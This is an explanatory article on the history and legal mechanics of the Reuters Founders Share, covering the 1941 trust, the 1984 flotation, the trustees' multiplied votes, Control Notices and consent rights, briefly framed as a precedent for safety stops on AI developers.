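# The Reuters Founders Share: How It Protects the Trust Principles and Whether It Could Carry a Safety Stop

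## The 1941 trust and the 1984 flotation

The Founders Share is a single share in Thomson Reuters Corporation, the Toronto-based company that owns the Reuters news agency. It pays no dividend but carries special voting and consent rights, which exist to protect the Trust Principles, five commitments on independence, integrity and freedom from bias. A separate company, now called Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, holds the share, and its directors, known as trustees, decide how to use it. Reuters set up the arrangement in 1984, when it sold shares to the public, and the share remained in place after the Canadian group Thomson took over Reuters in 2008.

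The Founders Share interests people who design oversight of AI developers because they face a similar problem. An AI company takes money from investors who want a return, and a safety stop (a power to halt the training, internal use or release of a model until a stated safety condition is met) will usually reduce that return. A company's promise to stop is worth little if the people who made it can withdraw it once it becomes expensive. The owners of Reuters made a comparable promise about news in 1941. Four decades later, their shares looked to be worth a billion pounds, and lawyers advised that the owners could cancel the promise by agreeing among themselves. The Founders Share resulted from the argument that followed.

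### The agreement of 1941

Julius Reuter opened a telegraph office near the London Stock Exchange in 1851, selling prices to business clients in Paris and London, and soon added general news. The news rarely covered its costs, so he funded it with commercial information and private telegrams, according to *Reuters* (Robertson and Chancellor, 1983), a long and hostile article in the Spectator magazine that helped to start the later row. In 1915, during the war and after the death of Reuter's son and successor, a group of buyers bought out all 1,200 shareholders because they feared that enemy interests might acquire the shares. The new head, Sir Roderick Jones, was also the government's director of propaganda, which hurt the agency's reputation. In 1925 he sold the agency to the Press Association, a co-operative of provincial newspapers. He later wrote that he could have listed it on the stock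 market, but that this would have opened it to "the menace of undesirable influence and perhaps control".

By 1940 the agency was short of money. *William Haley and the Trust Principles*, on The Baron, a website about Reuters and the people who worked there, describes how ministers kept it in business by paying an extra £18,000 a year for subscriptions. In return, Jones agreed that Reuters would "bear in mind any suggestions" from the government about its news. Some directors accepted his assurance that this changed nothing, but others, led by William Haley, who also ran the Manchester Guardian's business, did not, and Jones had to resign.

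The Newspaper Proprietors Association, the trade body of the London papers, then offered £170,000 for half of Reuters. Members of Parliament were alarmed that a few press owners might control the country's main source of foreign news, and they debated the sale on 22 October 1941. The sharpest criticism came from Samuel Storey, an MP who was also the chairman of Reuters. The owners had already proposed a trust to go with the sale, but Storey told the House that the trust "will have no real power", according to Hansard (1941), the official record of debates. The trustees would not hold the shares and could appoint only directors whom the shareholders had nominated, and the shareholders could end the trust at any time by winding up the company.

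Brendan Bracken, the Minister of Information, ruled out nationalisation, arguing that the world would discount news from an agency owned by the British government. He said in Hansard's *News Dissemination Reuters Limited* that he was instead negotiating with the owners and telling them that "some form of trusteeship" was desirable.

A week later the owners published the terms of an Agreement of Trust. They undertook to regard their shares as "in the nature of a trust rather than as an investment", and to keep Reuters out of the hands of any one faction. They appointed trustees to advise the board. The agreement would stand for at least 21 years, and after that nobody could amend or end it without the approval of the Lord Chief Justice, the senior judge in England. He could let it lapse only if circumstances had made its aims impracticable.

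Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the trust. The Baron credits Haley, who worded the principles himself, modelled them on the Manchester Guardian's and persuaded his fellow directors to adopt them. Robertson and Chancellor credit Parliament, and treat the Lord Chief Justice's role as a concession to MPs. The two accounts are broadly compatible. Storey's speech shows that a trust of some sort was under consideration before the debate, so Parliament did not invent it, though it may well have strengthened it.

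The present text, in Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles*, comes to this:

1. No single interest, group or faction may ever get hold of Reuters.
2. Thomson Reuters must at all times keep its integrity, independence and freedom from bias whole.
3. Reuters must supply reliable and unbiased news to its media subscribers and to the businesses, governments, institutions and individuals with which it has contracts.
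4. Thomson Reuters must pay proper regard to the many interests it serves besides the media.
5. Thomson Reuters must spare no effort to expand and adapt its news and other products, so as to keep its leading place in international news and information.

The changes to the principles since 1941 are small, but they tend to widen the commercial scope. The original third principle covered newspapers and agencies in Britain, the Dominions, the colonies and abroad, and the fifth aimed to keep Reuters the world's leading news agency. The wording now includes business customers and the whole information trade. The fifth principle has always been commercial, and in 1984 a Conservative MP used it to argue that selling shares to the public might fulfil the trust.

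### A secret subsidy

After the war the press associations of Australia and New Zealand joined the two British bodies as owners, and Reuters used the agreement to market itself abroad. Sir Christopher Chancellor, who ran the agency for many years, carried a copy in his pocket to show customers. An official wartime history, MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46*, called it "clearly impossible" for an agency with such a constitution to act as the government's concealed agent.

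In the late 1960s Reuters secretly took money from the British government to pay for an expansion in the Middle East that it could not afford. The Information Research Department, an anti-Soviet propaganda unit in the Foreign Office, wanted more Western news in the region and led the negotiations, according to The Baron's *Britain secretly funded Reuters in 1960s and 1970s* (2020). BBC's *How the UK secretly funded a Middle East news agency* reports that the government persuaded Reuters to set up a reporting service there and paid for it covertly through the BBC. The Associated Press' *Declassified Cold War papers show UK funded news agency* (2020) reports that the plan also covered Latin America. The authorised history of Reuters disclosed the funding in 1992, and the Foreign Office files released in 2020 supplied the detail, so the payments are very well attested.

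Hidden government funding is hard to reconcile with a public commitment to independence, whether or not the money altered any story. The agreement's safeguards were trustees who gave advice and a clause on share transfers, and neither could stop a covert subsidy. A share with extra votes would probably not have stopped it either, since the government was paying for a service and bought no part of the company.

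### The windfall

Rising profits unsettled the agreement. Reuters had begun selling financial data on screens through a service called Monitor, and by 1983 these sales made up about 90% of its business. Annual profit rose from roughly £4 million to more than £50 million in a few years. In 1982 the owners received their first dividend in forty years.

At that point the Press Association and the London publishers' body (by then the Newspaper Publishers Association) each held 41% of Reuters, and the Australian and New Zealand associations together held 16.4%, including New Zealand's 2.72%, according to The Press' *Reuters float profit not yet calculated* (1984). Stockbrokers valued Reuters at £1 billion or more. On that figure, Robertson and Chancellor put the stakes of Lord Matthews, of the Daily Express, and Lord Rothermere, of the Daily Mail, at £120 million each, and Rupert Murdoch's at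 £114 million. The Mirror newspapers' stake, at about £80 million, was worth more than twice as much as the newspapers themselves. In 1981 three Reuters executives had bought shares valued at about £147 each, which the tax authorities now valued at more than £6,200 each.

The owners had good business reasons to sell. Rivals in the United States were spending heavily on technology, and several of the newspapers were losing money while most of their wealth was in one asset they could not sell. Critics replied that Reuters had no debts and could pay for its own growth, and that most of the proceeds would go to the newspapers. Reuters journalists feared for the unprofitable parts of the service, especially in poorer countries, because new shareholders would be entitled to question keeping reporters in places that earned the agency nothing.

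In a Commons debate on 27 January 1984, Nicholas Lyell, a Conservative MP and barrister, argued that the 1941 agreement was not legally a trust, though it should have been an obstacle to the flotation (Hansard 1984). A trust exists when someone holds property for the benefit of others and a court can enforce that duty. Lyell said that the trustees owned nothing, that no identifiable beneficiary could sue, and that the phrase "in the nature of a trust" suggested something short of one. Bryan Gould, a Labour MP and lawyer, agreed. He said the document was a contract, so it bound each owner to the others, but all of them together could cancel it, including the provision about the Lord Chief Justice.

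The Lord Chief Justice's role had no legal force anyway, because two private parties cannot impose a duty on a judge by naming his office in a deed. Two weeks later, ministers told the Lords that he had known nothing of the role until newspapers mentioned it in November 1983, and that no record showed whether anyone had consulted his predecessor in 1941 (Hansard, 1984). The Attorney General had said that he could act only if the trust was charitable, and that he saw no evidence that it was (Hansard, 1983). Storey was right that the trust was weak, though not about exactly how to get out of it.

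James Callaghan, the former Labour prime minister, did not think the legal answer settled the matter. He argued that the owners had given the undertaking to satisfy Parliament and had used it to their advantage ever since. He also asked what would stop the owners from dropping a new promise if they could drop the 1941 one when it suited them, an objection that any replacement had to meet.

### Shares, votes and golden shares

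An ordinary share in a company normally entitles its holder to part of any dividend and to one vote at shareholders' meetings, which elect the directors. Anyone with more than half the votes can therefore choose the board and, through it, run the company.

These rights come from the articles of association, the company's written constitution, which can create classes of share with different rights. A share might carry ten votes, no votes, or votes that exist only when a stated event occurs. In Britain, shareholders can normally change the articles with three-quarters of the votes cast, so a clause requiring the company to remain independent protects its independence only until enough shareholders vote to remove it.

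A golden share is a way round that difficulty. It is a single share whose holder can outvote or block all the other shareholders, but only on specified matters. The company's articles normally include changes to the share's own rights among those matters, so the other shareholders cannot vote its powers away without the holder's consent. This partly answers Callaghan. Under the 1941 agreement, only the people who had made the promise could enforce it. A golden share gives that power to someone else, who need not have anything to gain from a sale.

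The British government had been using special shares in the industries it was privatising, and Kenneth Baker, the minister who answered the Commons debate, cited them as a precedent. The government held special shares in the oil company Britoil and in Cable and Wireless. It planned one for British Telecom that would let it refuse changes to the articles on matters such as the bar on holdings above 15%. Gould pointed out that in those companies a government held the share and was unlikely to abandon the share's purpose because of the stock price. Reuters had no government in that role, and commercial pressure on private owners had caused the problem in the first place.

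### The investors' objection

The merchant bank S. G. Warburg had set out the Reuters board's options in a report dated 7 October 1983. Austin Mitchell, the Labour MP who opened the Commons debate, read from it. Splitting the news agency from the trading services would have let the owners sell the profitable part, but the management thought this impractical because the data sold on the reputation of the news. Shares without votes would have fetched a poor price. That left two schemes. In one, the public would buy shares with restricted votes while the existing owners kept 30% of the company. In the other, the owners would keep very little, and trustees would hold a "master share" that could stop anyone from gaining control but "could not be used to exercise positive control".

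The first plan favoured the newspapers that owned Reuters. Sir Bernard Braine, a Conservative critic of the sale, understood that it would give them more than half the votes with less than 30% of the shares. Supporters argued that the newspapers depended on Reuters for honest news and so had good reason to protect it.

Britain's pension funds and insurance companies were the natural buyers for an issue of this size, but their two trade associations told the Guardian that they were "fundamentally opposed" to a favoured set of voting shares for the newspaper owners, according to The Press' *Funds resist Reuter scheme* (1984). They had a standing rule that the people who put up a company's money should be able to control it. Geoffrey Musson, who chaired the National Association of Pension Funds, worried that outside investors would have no power to change the management if the company did badly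 in ten or fifteen years. A fund manager warned that partial voting rights would mean "a significant price discount".

Braine thought the investors were right, and that this was the dilemma. Conceding to them would weaken the protection against a takeover, but keeping it would lower the price, and the owners who had to choose wanted the money.

Financial circles in London then proposed what Warburg had already sketched, a golden share held by a neutral board of trustees and usable only in defined emergencies such as a takeover bid or a threat to the integrity of the news. Investors had reason to prefer this to a favoured class of shares, which would have let the newspapers win every vote, whether or not the agency's independence was at stake. With a golden share, ordinary shareholders would run the company except in those emergencies. But the same limits meant that the trustees could not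 direct the company. They could refuse a buyer, but nobody suggested that they should be able to order Reuters to keep an office open in a country where it lost money, although its journalists feared most for such offices.

In the Lords, Lord Grimond, a former Liberal leader, supported the idea from his experience as a trustee of the Guardian newspapers. Those trustees owned the paper and so could make their views count, unlike the many other bodies set up to watch over newspapers. He wanted the Reuters trustees to have a real sanction too, through a special class of share "or even one share".

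### What the owners settled on

Reuters listed its shares in London and New York on 4 June 1984, using both devices. The original owners kept A shares, which carried four votes each and did not trade on the exchange. The public could buy B shares, which carried one vote each. Papers Past records that outsiders bought about 38% of the B shares. According to Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2018), a separate Founders Share gave the trustees power to limit any one shareholder to 15% and to veto certain changes to the company's constitution.

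The investors did not get rid of the weighted votes they had objected to, but they bought anyway, at a lower price than the early talk had promised. *Proprietors good and bad* (Johnson, 1984) put the company's value at £825 million, against the £1.5 billion once predicted. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the voting structure and how much from overexcited early guesses. Several groups sold only part of their holdings: Thomson took out a little over £20 million, the Daily Mail group £14.9 million and the Mirror group £10.4 million. Murdoch sold nothing, according to Time's *Reuters' Hot Financial Flash*.

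Four days after the listing the chairman, Sir Denis Hamilton, told the company's annual lunch that the trustees would "forcefully guarantee that no marauder will get control". The Baron's *End of an era* (2009), which quotes him, also notes that this barrier was eventually overcome. In 1984, though, the trustees were a second line of defence, because the newspaper associations still had enough votes to defeat a bidder themselves.

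That changed within five years. The owners wanted to be able to sell, but the A shares made this difficult. When Murdoch decided to raise cash from his stake in 1988, he needed the approval of other Reuters shareholders to dispose of most of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Murdoch to Sell Part of Reuters Stock*. In 1989 the board asked shareholders to convert every A share into a B share with a single vote, according to WatersTechnology's *Reuters Proposes One Class Of Common Stock*. The 97.3 million A shares were under a quarter of the company's roughly 412 million shares, but at four votes each they carried some 389 million votes, against roughly 315 million for everyone else. Tech Monitor reported that the conversion would cut the newspaper groups' share of the votes from 54% to 22%. The company hoped that a single class would make it easier to list on foreign exchanges and pay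 for acquisitions. The change also left the newspapers without enough votes to defeat a hostile bidder on their own, so that task fell to the trustees and their one share.

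## How the share outvotes a large shareholder

The trustees can normally attend and speak at Thomson Reuters shareholders' meetings, but they have no general vote. They gain one when someone they have not approved builds up a large holding. The number of votes they can cast then depends on the size of that holding and on who owns the rest of the company.

### The ceiling before 2008

Until the Thomson takeover, the 15% limit capped any single holder's votes, according to Tech Monitor. Anyone who exceeded it lost the votes on the excess shares and had to sell them.

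Suppose a buyer holds 40m of a company's 100m shares and proposes a resolution, perhaps to elect its own candidates to the board. Other shareholders cast 10m votes for it and 40m against, and the rest do not vote. With one vote per share, the resolution passes by 50m to 40m. Under the old ceiling, the buyer could have voted only 15m of its shares, so the resolution would have failed by 25m to 40m. The buyer would then have had to sell its other 25m shares.

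A flat ceiling on shareholdings would rule out a controlling owner such as Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, which owns about 70% of the merged company's shares. The present articles instead let an unapproved buyer acquire any number of shares, keep them and collect the dividends. The trustees receive extra votes, which are meant to prevent the buyer from using those shares to gain control.

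### Which articles apply

Thomson Reuters' *Restated Articles of Incorporation*, a draft for the 2008 merger, set out the new scheme. At first the merged group had two listed parent companies, one in Ontario and one in Britain, and the trustees held a Founders Share in each. The draft therefore covered two sets of shareholders voting in parallel. On joint decisions, for example, the trustees could copy the votes of both companies' shareholders.

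In September 2009 the group brought everything under the Ontario parent. The British company cancelled its Founders Share after satisfying the trustees that this would substantially preserve their legal rights, and the rules for parallel voting were later removed from the articles. The current text took effect on 1 October 2018 and appears in Thomson Reuters' *Form 6-K* (2018), a filing with the US securities regulator. Its percentages, multiplier and clause against legal challenge are the same as in the 2008 draft.

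The list of steps that need the trustees' consent has also changed since the 2008 draft, and the first and third Trust Principles now refer to Reuters instead of the whole group. The voting triggers, however, still count shares in Thomson Reuters Corporation. This makes little difference as long as the corporation owns the news agency, because whoever controls the corporation also controls the agency. If the agency left the group, the trustees' votes in the corporation would no longer protect it, and the trustees would have to rely on their right to refuse consent to a sale.

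The company reorganised its shares again in May 2026, when it returned $605 million to shareholders and reduced the number of shares. The plan temporarily added a second class of common shares. According to Thomson Reuters' *Form 6-K* (2026), the last step of the plan deleted that class and restored the articles' previous wording, so the 2018 rules still apply.

### The hundredfold vote

The first trigger is owning 15% or more of the voting shares without the trustees' approval, which makes the owner an Acquiring Person. The company had 444.8m common shares in March 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), so a buyer would have needed about 66.7m. The board must write to the Acquiring Person and the trustees, giving the number of shares and the names of any entities through which the person holds them.

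The trustees may then vote on everything put to the shareholders, whether or not it concerns the news, but they cannot choose which way to vote. The company counts how the shareholders other than the Acquiring Person voted, and the trustees cast all those votes again, multiplied by one hundred, including abstentions and votes withheld. They must cast all of these or none, so they cannot cast only the votes against a resolution they dislike.

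In the example of the buyer with 40m shares, the count looks like this:

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 40m | 0 |
| Other shareholders | 10m | 40m |
| **Total without the trustees** | **50m** | **40m** |
| Trustees | 1,000m | 4,000m |
| **Total with the trustees** | **1,050m** | **4,040m** |

The resolution would have passed, but the trustees' votes defeat it by a wide margin. The buyer's 40m shares fall from 44% of the votes cast to less than 1% once the trustees vote. Each share voted by anyone else counts 101 times, once for its owner and a hundred times through the trustees, so the buyer's shares carry about as much weight as 396,000 shares held by others. They can decide the result only if the other shareholders are almost exactly split.

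The multiplier also counters the advantage that low turnout normally gives a large holder. Suppose only 10m of the other 60m shares vote, 4m for the resolution and 6m against. The buyer would win by 44m to 6m without the trustees' votes, but loses by 444m to 606m once they are counted.

The trustees' number of votes depends on the number of other votes, so the board must calculate it before they vote and give them a signed certificate of the result.

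### When the other shareholders side with the buyer

The trustees' hundredfold vote multiplies the other shareholders' votes without changing the proportions among them. Suppose those shareholders like the buyer's plan and vote 35m for it and 15m against, and the buyer adds 40m votes in favour. The resolution passes by 75m to 15m without the trustees and by 3,575m to 1,515m with them. The trustees could not use the hundredfold vote to stop it, even if they believed the buyer would damage the agency's independence.

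In effect, the trustees choose whether to count the buyer's votes or almost leave them out, so they can decide the result only when the two counts would differ. Thomson Reuters tells investors that in general the trustees' votes will be enough "to negate the voting power of the acquiring person" or to make up the required majority. The hundredfold vote cancels the buyer's votes, but this defeats the buyer only if most of the other voting shareholders are against the buyer.

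This is a serious limit, because the other shareholders may well side with the buyer. A buyer that wants control will often offer a good price, and a pension fund has no particular reason to value independent news above that. But the rule answers much of the pension funds' 1984 objection, since at this stage the trustees can only strengthen the view of the independent shareholders.

The hundredfold vote also makes no practical difference while Woodbridge owns 70% of the shares. Woodbridge is an Approved Person, so the trustees would copy its votes along with everybody else's, and Woodbridge would win these votes anyway.

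### Finding out who holds the shares

The company has to know whose votes the trustees should not multiply. If a buyer hides some of its shares with a friend, the trustees will cast one hundred extra votes for each of the friend's votes. Suppose the buyer has 40m shares, the friend has 12m, and the holders of the other 48m cast 20m votes for the buyer's resolution and 28m against. If the company treats the friend as independent, the resolution passes by 3,272m votes to 2,828m. If it attributes the friend's shares to the buyer, the resolution fails by 2,072m to 2,828m.

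The articles therefore define ownership broadly. A buyer's holding includes:

- shares that its affiliates and associates own
- shares that it has a right to acquire within 60 days, for instance through an option
- shares that belong to anyone acting in concert with it

The company presumes that people are acting in concert if they have even an informal understanding to buy shares or to vote together. An individual's associates include a spouse or relative in the same home. The articles exempt certain holders who do not control the shares in their names, such as securities depositaries and trustees who only follow instructions. They also exempt underwriters, the banks that handle a new issue of shares, for up to a year.

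Nobody has to declare a holding under these rules until the board asks. The board may require a declaration from any shareholder, or from anybody else it is reasonable to ask, and must do so if the trustees request it. It can insist on a statutory declaration, which under Canadian law has the same force as a statement made on oath. The person has 14 days to reply. Anyone who misses the deadline becomes an Acquiring Person, however few shares they own, until the board is satisfied that they are not one. The board can also treat somebody as an Acquiring Person if it reasonably suspects that they are one and its own inquiries have not settled the question.

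At 15%, the trustees depend heavily on the board. The board's calculations and decisions on these matters are final if it makes them in good faith, and nobody can overturn them by showing that the facts were wrong. A board that did not want to find an Acquiring Person might be slow to recognise one. The articles partly guard against this by requiring any director who has reason to believe that somebody is an Acquiring Person to tell the trustees as well as the board.

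### The Control Notice

The second trigger is 30% of the voting shares, and the trustees can act on their own judgement. They may send the company a Control Notice if they conclude both that there are reasonable grounds for believing an unapproved person has 30% or is trying to get it, and that the hundredfold vote is not enough to uphold the Trust Principles.

Directors who learn of facts pointing to such a holding must tell the rest of the board, which must inform the trustees in writing. The trustees do not have to wait for this, or for the buyer to reach 30%. A bidder that owned hardly any shares could prompt a Control Notice by offering to buy the whole company.

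Only one trustee needs to sign the notice, even though it exercises the share's strongest power and a certificate of consent needs two trustees' signatures. The signature is only a formal step, and the Founders Share Company has its own rules on how the trustees reach decisions.

The articles make the trustees' opinion "conclusive, final and binding on all Persons concerned". Nobody may challenge the notice on the ground that the trustees had no reasonable basis for it, or that they relied on incorrect facts, "or on any other ground whatsoever". The trustees must believe that reasonable grounds exist, but the clause leaves no way to test whether those grounds exist.

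The likely purpose is to prevent delay, since a takeover can be over in weeks and a bidder with good lawyers could otherwise keep the trustees in court until after the vote. The drawback is that shareholders have little protection against a mistaken notice. Unlike the matching clause for the board, the trustees' clause is not limited to decisions made in good faith. An Ontario court might still hear a claim that the trustees had acted dishonestly, whatever the articles provide.

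Once the company receives the notice, a different set of voting rights replaces the hundredfold vote. These rights last until the trustees withdraw the notice, which they must do as soon as practicable after concluding that no unapproved person has 30% or is trying to get it. This too is for the trustees to judge, and they can issue another notice later. While the notice is in force, they can call shareholders' meetings for any purpose and send a statement of up to 5,000 words with the invitation. Without a notice, they must first ask the board to call a meeting, and can call one themselves only if the board has not acted within seven days.

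### How many votes the notice brings

The number of votes the trustees may cast depends on how much of the company Approved Persons own. If Approved Persons own 35% or less, or if there are none, the trustees may cast enough votes to pass or defeat any resolution.

This closes the gap in the hundredfold vote. Suppose there is no Approved Person, the buyer votes 40m shares for a resolution, and the other shareholders split 35m for and 15m against. The trustees can defeat the resolution by casting a little over 60m votes against it. They can also pass a resolution that every other shareholder opposes, so they could call a meeting, propose a new board and elect it. While the notice stands and there is no large approved owner, the trustees therefore have the positive control that Warburg's 1983 plan ruled out.

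If Approved Persons own more than 35% but less than the majority that a resolution needs, the trustees have to share power with them. An ordinary resolution needs more than half the votes, and a special resolution, which a company uses for matters such as changing its articles, needs two-thirds. The trustees receive whichever of these is larger:

- the votes of all Acquiring Persons, plus one
- the number that, added to the votes of the Approved Persons, makes up the required majority of all the votes that shareholders could cast

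Suppose an Approved Person has 40m shares, an unapproved buyer has 35m and everybody else has 25m. The first calculation gives the trustees 35,000,001 votes. The second gives them just over 20m on an ordinary resolution, because adding those to the Approved Person's 40m makes just over half of the new total of about 120m. The trustees get the larger number, 35,000,001. Together with the Approved Person they have 75,000,001 votes, against 60m for the buyer and the other shareholders combined.

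If the Approved Person voted with the buyer, the two would have 75m votes, and the trustees would have only 60,000,001 even with everybody else's support. But the second calculation includes an Approved Person's votes only if it casts them in line with its terms of approval, the agreement it made with the trustees. If it broke those terms, its 40m votes would not be counted and the trustees would need a majority by themselves. They would then have 100,000,001 votes, one more than all the other shareholders put together.

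The 35% figure fits the 30% trigger. If an Approved Person holds 35% and the trustees match the votes of a buyer that holds 30%, they have 65% between them, exactly as much as the buyer and everybody else. If the Approved Person holds more than 35%, the trustees only have to match that buyer's votes for the two of them to win an ordinary resolution together.

The second calculation matters when the buyer does not yet have many shares. If the buyer in the example were a new bidder with less than 15%, and there were no other Acquiring Person, the first calculation would give the trustees one vote. The second would still give them 20,000,001, which together with the Approved Person's 40m is enough to outvote the other 60m shares. It also gives the trustees more votes on special resolutions. They would need 80m in this example, because adding the 40m approved shares makes 120m, which is two-thirds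 of the 180m total.

These figures include the trustees' own votes in the total, which is the natural meaning of the votes of "all shareholders", though the articles do not state this explicitly. If the total excluded those votes, the trustees would have only 35,000,001 votes on a special resolution, and they and the Approved Person could not reach two-thirds if everybody else voted against them.

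The trustees have no votes if Approved Persons own at least the required majority and vote as their terms of approval require. That majority depends on the type of resolution. If an Approved Person owned 60% of the shares, the trustees could not vote on an ordinary resolution, but they would have 20m votes for every 100m shares on a special one.

Woodbridge's 70% is above both thresholds, so a Control Notice would give the trustees no votes today. The voting scheme relies on Woodbridge, which could defeat an unwelcome buyer alone and has agreed to use its votes in support of the Trust Principles.

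The articles do not clearly cover a breach of that agreement by an owner of this size. The rule that takes away the trustees' votes applies only if the Approved Person votes as it promised. The rule that would give them extra votes applies only if Approved Persons own less than the required majority. An owner with 70% that broke its promise would fall under neither rule, and no other rule gives the trustees votes in that case. A court might read the articles more generously, but on the wording alone the trustees would have to enforce the agreement as a contract.

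While Woodbridge keeps its 70%, another buyer could reach 30% only by acquiring practically every other share, so a serious bid for control would have to include Woodbridge's shares. If Woodbridge sold them all to a buyer the trustees had not approved, no Approved Person would be left, and the trustees could use a Control Notice to outvote the new owner on everything, despite its 70%. A buyer would presumably not pay for control on those terms, so Woodbridge would need the trustees to approve the buyer to get a full price.

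### The quorum rule

A quorum is the minimum attendance that makes a meeting valid. At Thomson Reuters, two people with the right to vote are normally enough, and so is a representative of the Founders Share Company alone. But if the agenda includes any resolution on which the trustees can vote, the meeting has no quorum for any purpose unless the trustees attend or send a proxy.

This helps the trustees when the hundredfold vote is not enough. If most other shareholders support a buyer with 20%, the trustees would lose the vote, but they can prevent it from taking place by staying away. They can do the same while a Control Notice is in force, if they have votes under it. A shareholder who ignores a request for a declaration could also give them this option, because that person becomes an Acquiring Person and the trustees gain the right to vote.

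Staying away is a crude tactic because it stops the whole meeting, including any business the trustees want done. It is probably more useful for gaining time than for settling a dispute. Neither staying away nor the trustees' extra votes affect decisions that the directors can take without asking the shareholders.

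## What the company may not do without the trustees' consent

The hundredfold vote and the Control Notice do not protect the trustees against Woodbridge, so the articles also list steps that the company may not take without the trustees' prior written consent. These consent rights apply at all times, whoever owns the shares.

If the trustees do not respond to a request for consent, that counts as refusal. The company has consent only when its registered office receives a certificate confirming that the trustees passed a resolution to give it. The articles of Thomson Reuters set no deadline after which the company may go ahead without the certificate, and they do not require the trustees to give reasons.

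### Why a majority cannot abolish the share

Woodbridge alone has enough votes to pass a special resolution, and so to rewrite the articles. In March 2026 it held 313.1 million common shares, about 16.6 million more than two-thirds of the total. In Thomson Reuters' *Management Proxy Circular and Notice of Special Meeting of Shareholders* (2026), the board sought approval for that year's $605 million payment and told investors to expect the resolution to pass because Woodbridge would support it.

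Without further protection, Woodbridge could delete the Founders Share at a meeting of the same kind. To prevent this, the company needs the trustees' consent to do any of the following:

- change the share's rights, "whether directly or indirectly"
- cancel, buy back, split or exchange the share, or reduce its stated capital (the amount in the company's books for it)
- change the permitted number of Founders Shares, which is one, or let other shares convert into them
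- raise a lower-ranking class of shares to the Founders Share's level or above
- create a new class of voting shares, or issue any voting shares except common shares (both rules exempt a type of preference share that votes only after the company has missed eight quarterly dividends)
- amend or remove the articles and by-laws that protect the share, or ratify a breach of them, which means forgiving it afterwards by a vote
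- wind up the company
- transfer Reuters outside the group, or make a material acquisition or disposal in its business

The list of consent rights is itself one of the protected articles, so Woodbridge could not delete the list and then the share. The protected articles also include the Trust Principles and a clause that entitles the press associations of Britain, Australia and New Zealand to buy Reuters news at an agreed price.

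The trustees also vote as a separate, one-member class on any resolution about a matter on the list. If they voted against it, the resolution would fail even if every common share were voted for it. Because they have a vote, the quorum rule applies too.

Some items on the list block ways around the voting rules. The 15% trigger is based on the number of shares held, but a new class could carry many votes per share. Suppose a company with 100m common shares issued 1m new shares with 1,000 votes each to a friendly investor. The investor would own less than 1% of the voting shares, below the trigger, but would have about 91% of the votes. The trustees can prevent this by refusing consent to the new class. If the company could issue a second Founders Share, it could give that share to a more obliging holder. Winding up the company would end the Founders Share, and the liquidator could sell Reuters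 to anybody.

The rule on new share classes also covers routine transactions. The temporary class of common shares in the May 2026 plan carried one vote per share, according to Thomson Reuters, so the articles as worded required the trustees' consent to create it.

These protections prevent Woodbridge from changing the arrangement alone, but they depend on the trustees' judgement. If the trustees agree, a special resolution can change anything, including the Trust Principles. This happened in 2018, when the trustees agreed to limit the first and third principles to Reuters as part of a wider deal.

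### Mergers and the sale of Reuters

The 2008 draft gave the trustees wider control over the group's structure. According to Thomson Reuters, the company needed their consent to merge with another company, to carry out a reorganisation that went beyond its own group, or to pay a dividend in property, such as shares in a subsidiary. The 2018 list includes none of these, but it does include the consent right over Reuters, which the 2008 draft did not.

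The trustees' control is therefore limited more closely to the agency. The company could now spin off its legal publishing business to shareholders without the trustees' consent, but not Reuters. A merger of the whole company would still need consent if it changed the share's rights or transferred any part of Reuters to someone else. Thomson Reuters could probably absorb another business without consent if it left both the share and the agency as they were.

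The articles define a transfer of Reuters broadly, to include a gift, a mortgage and any arrangement that passes on even part of the ownership or economic exposure. The company would need consent to sell a 10% stake in the agency, or to pledge the agency's shares to a bank as security for a loan. An agreement to do either also counts as a transfer, so the company must get consent before signing.

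Smaller deals are more open to dispute, because the trustees' consent covers only a "material" acquisition or disposal, and the articles do not define "material". A general clause near the end makes the board's decisions under the articles "final and binding", and a board might argue that this lets it decide what is material. A court might well be reluctant to let the company set the limits of a right meant to restrain it. Cuts are even harder to fit within the wording. A company can close an office without transferring anything to anyone else, so the closure would not normally be a disposal.

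### The Reuters Support Agreement

A contract called the Reuters Support Agreement gives the trustees the same consent right over Reuters. The Founders Share Company first signed it with Thomson Reuters and its main Reuters subsidiary in 2018. Thomson Reuters filed the current version in December 2020, when a Swiss subsidiary joined the agreement after taking over an important news contract.

The contract adds to the articles by binding the subsidiaries directly and by requiring them and the parent to give the trustees reasonable notice of any deal that needs consent, along with any further information the trustees reasonably request.

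But the contract also requires each party to make its determinations "in good faith and acting reasonably", and the articles attach no such condition to the trustees' consent. If the trustees refused a generous offer for Reuters from a respectable buyer, the company could argue that the refusal was unreasonable and so breached the contract. The trustees could answer that the articles give them a separate right to refuse. They seem to have the better argument, since consent under the contract would not remove the need for consent under the articles, but the company would have a claim it could take to court.

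The agreement also protects Reuters' income. When Thomson Reuters sold most of its financial data business in 2018, the new owners signed a 30-year contract for Reuters news, according to Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) now owns the business, and Thomson Reuters reports that it gets about 5% of its total revenue from the contract, more than from any other customer. Thomson Reuters must invest all of these fees in Reuters. It needs the trustees' consent to change the contract in a way that would reduce the annual fee, significantly raise Reuters' costs without repayment, or alter any term about the Trust Principles.

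The trustees have no consent right over Reuters' budget, but the agreement sets some standards for how the group treats the agency. Thomson Reuters must keep Reuters as a separate business unit, free from "undue influence" by the group's management, and no other unit may run a multimedia news service. The stated aim is to give Reuters a reasonable degree of autonomy, comparable to that of the group's largest units. If it is unclear how these standards apply, the company must consult the trustees and consider their views.

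Reuters must also have access to capital, including enough to meet its contracts, on terms consistent with those for other units. Thomson Reuters decides what is consistent, but must do so reasonably. A deep cut that fell equally on every unit would probably comply if Reuters could still fulfil its contracts, while a cut aimed at Reuters alone would be easier to challenge.

The fifth Trust Principle is to spare no effort to expand and develop the services. The trustees conceded that, for news, the group satisfies this principle by performing the Support Agreement. This makes it difficult for them to argue that the principle requires more spending on journalism than the agreement does. Since March 2024 either side has been able to reassess this, but only against criteria both have agreed in advance, and both must sign any amendment.

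The trustees have a stronger right of review if control of Thomson Reuters or Reuters changes, or if the LSEG news contract ends. The companies must then work together to revise the agreement to include what the trustees reasonably require to keep the Trust Principles in force. Ending the agreement requires the written consent of all four parties. Three of them belong to the Thomson Reuters group, so in practice the decision lies with the trustees.

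### The deed with the press associations

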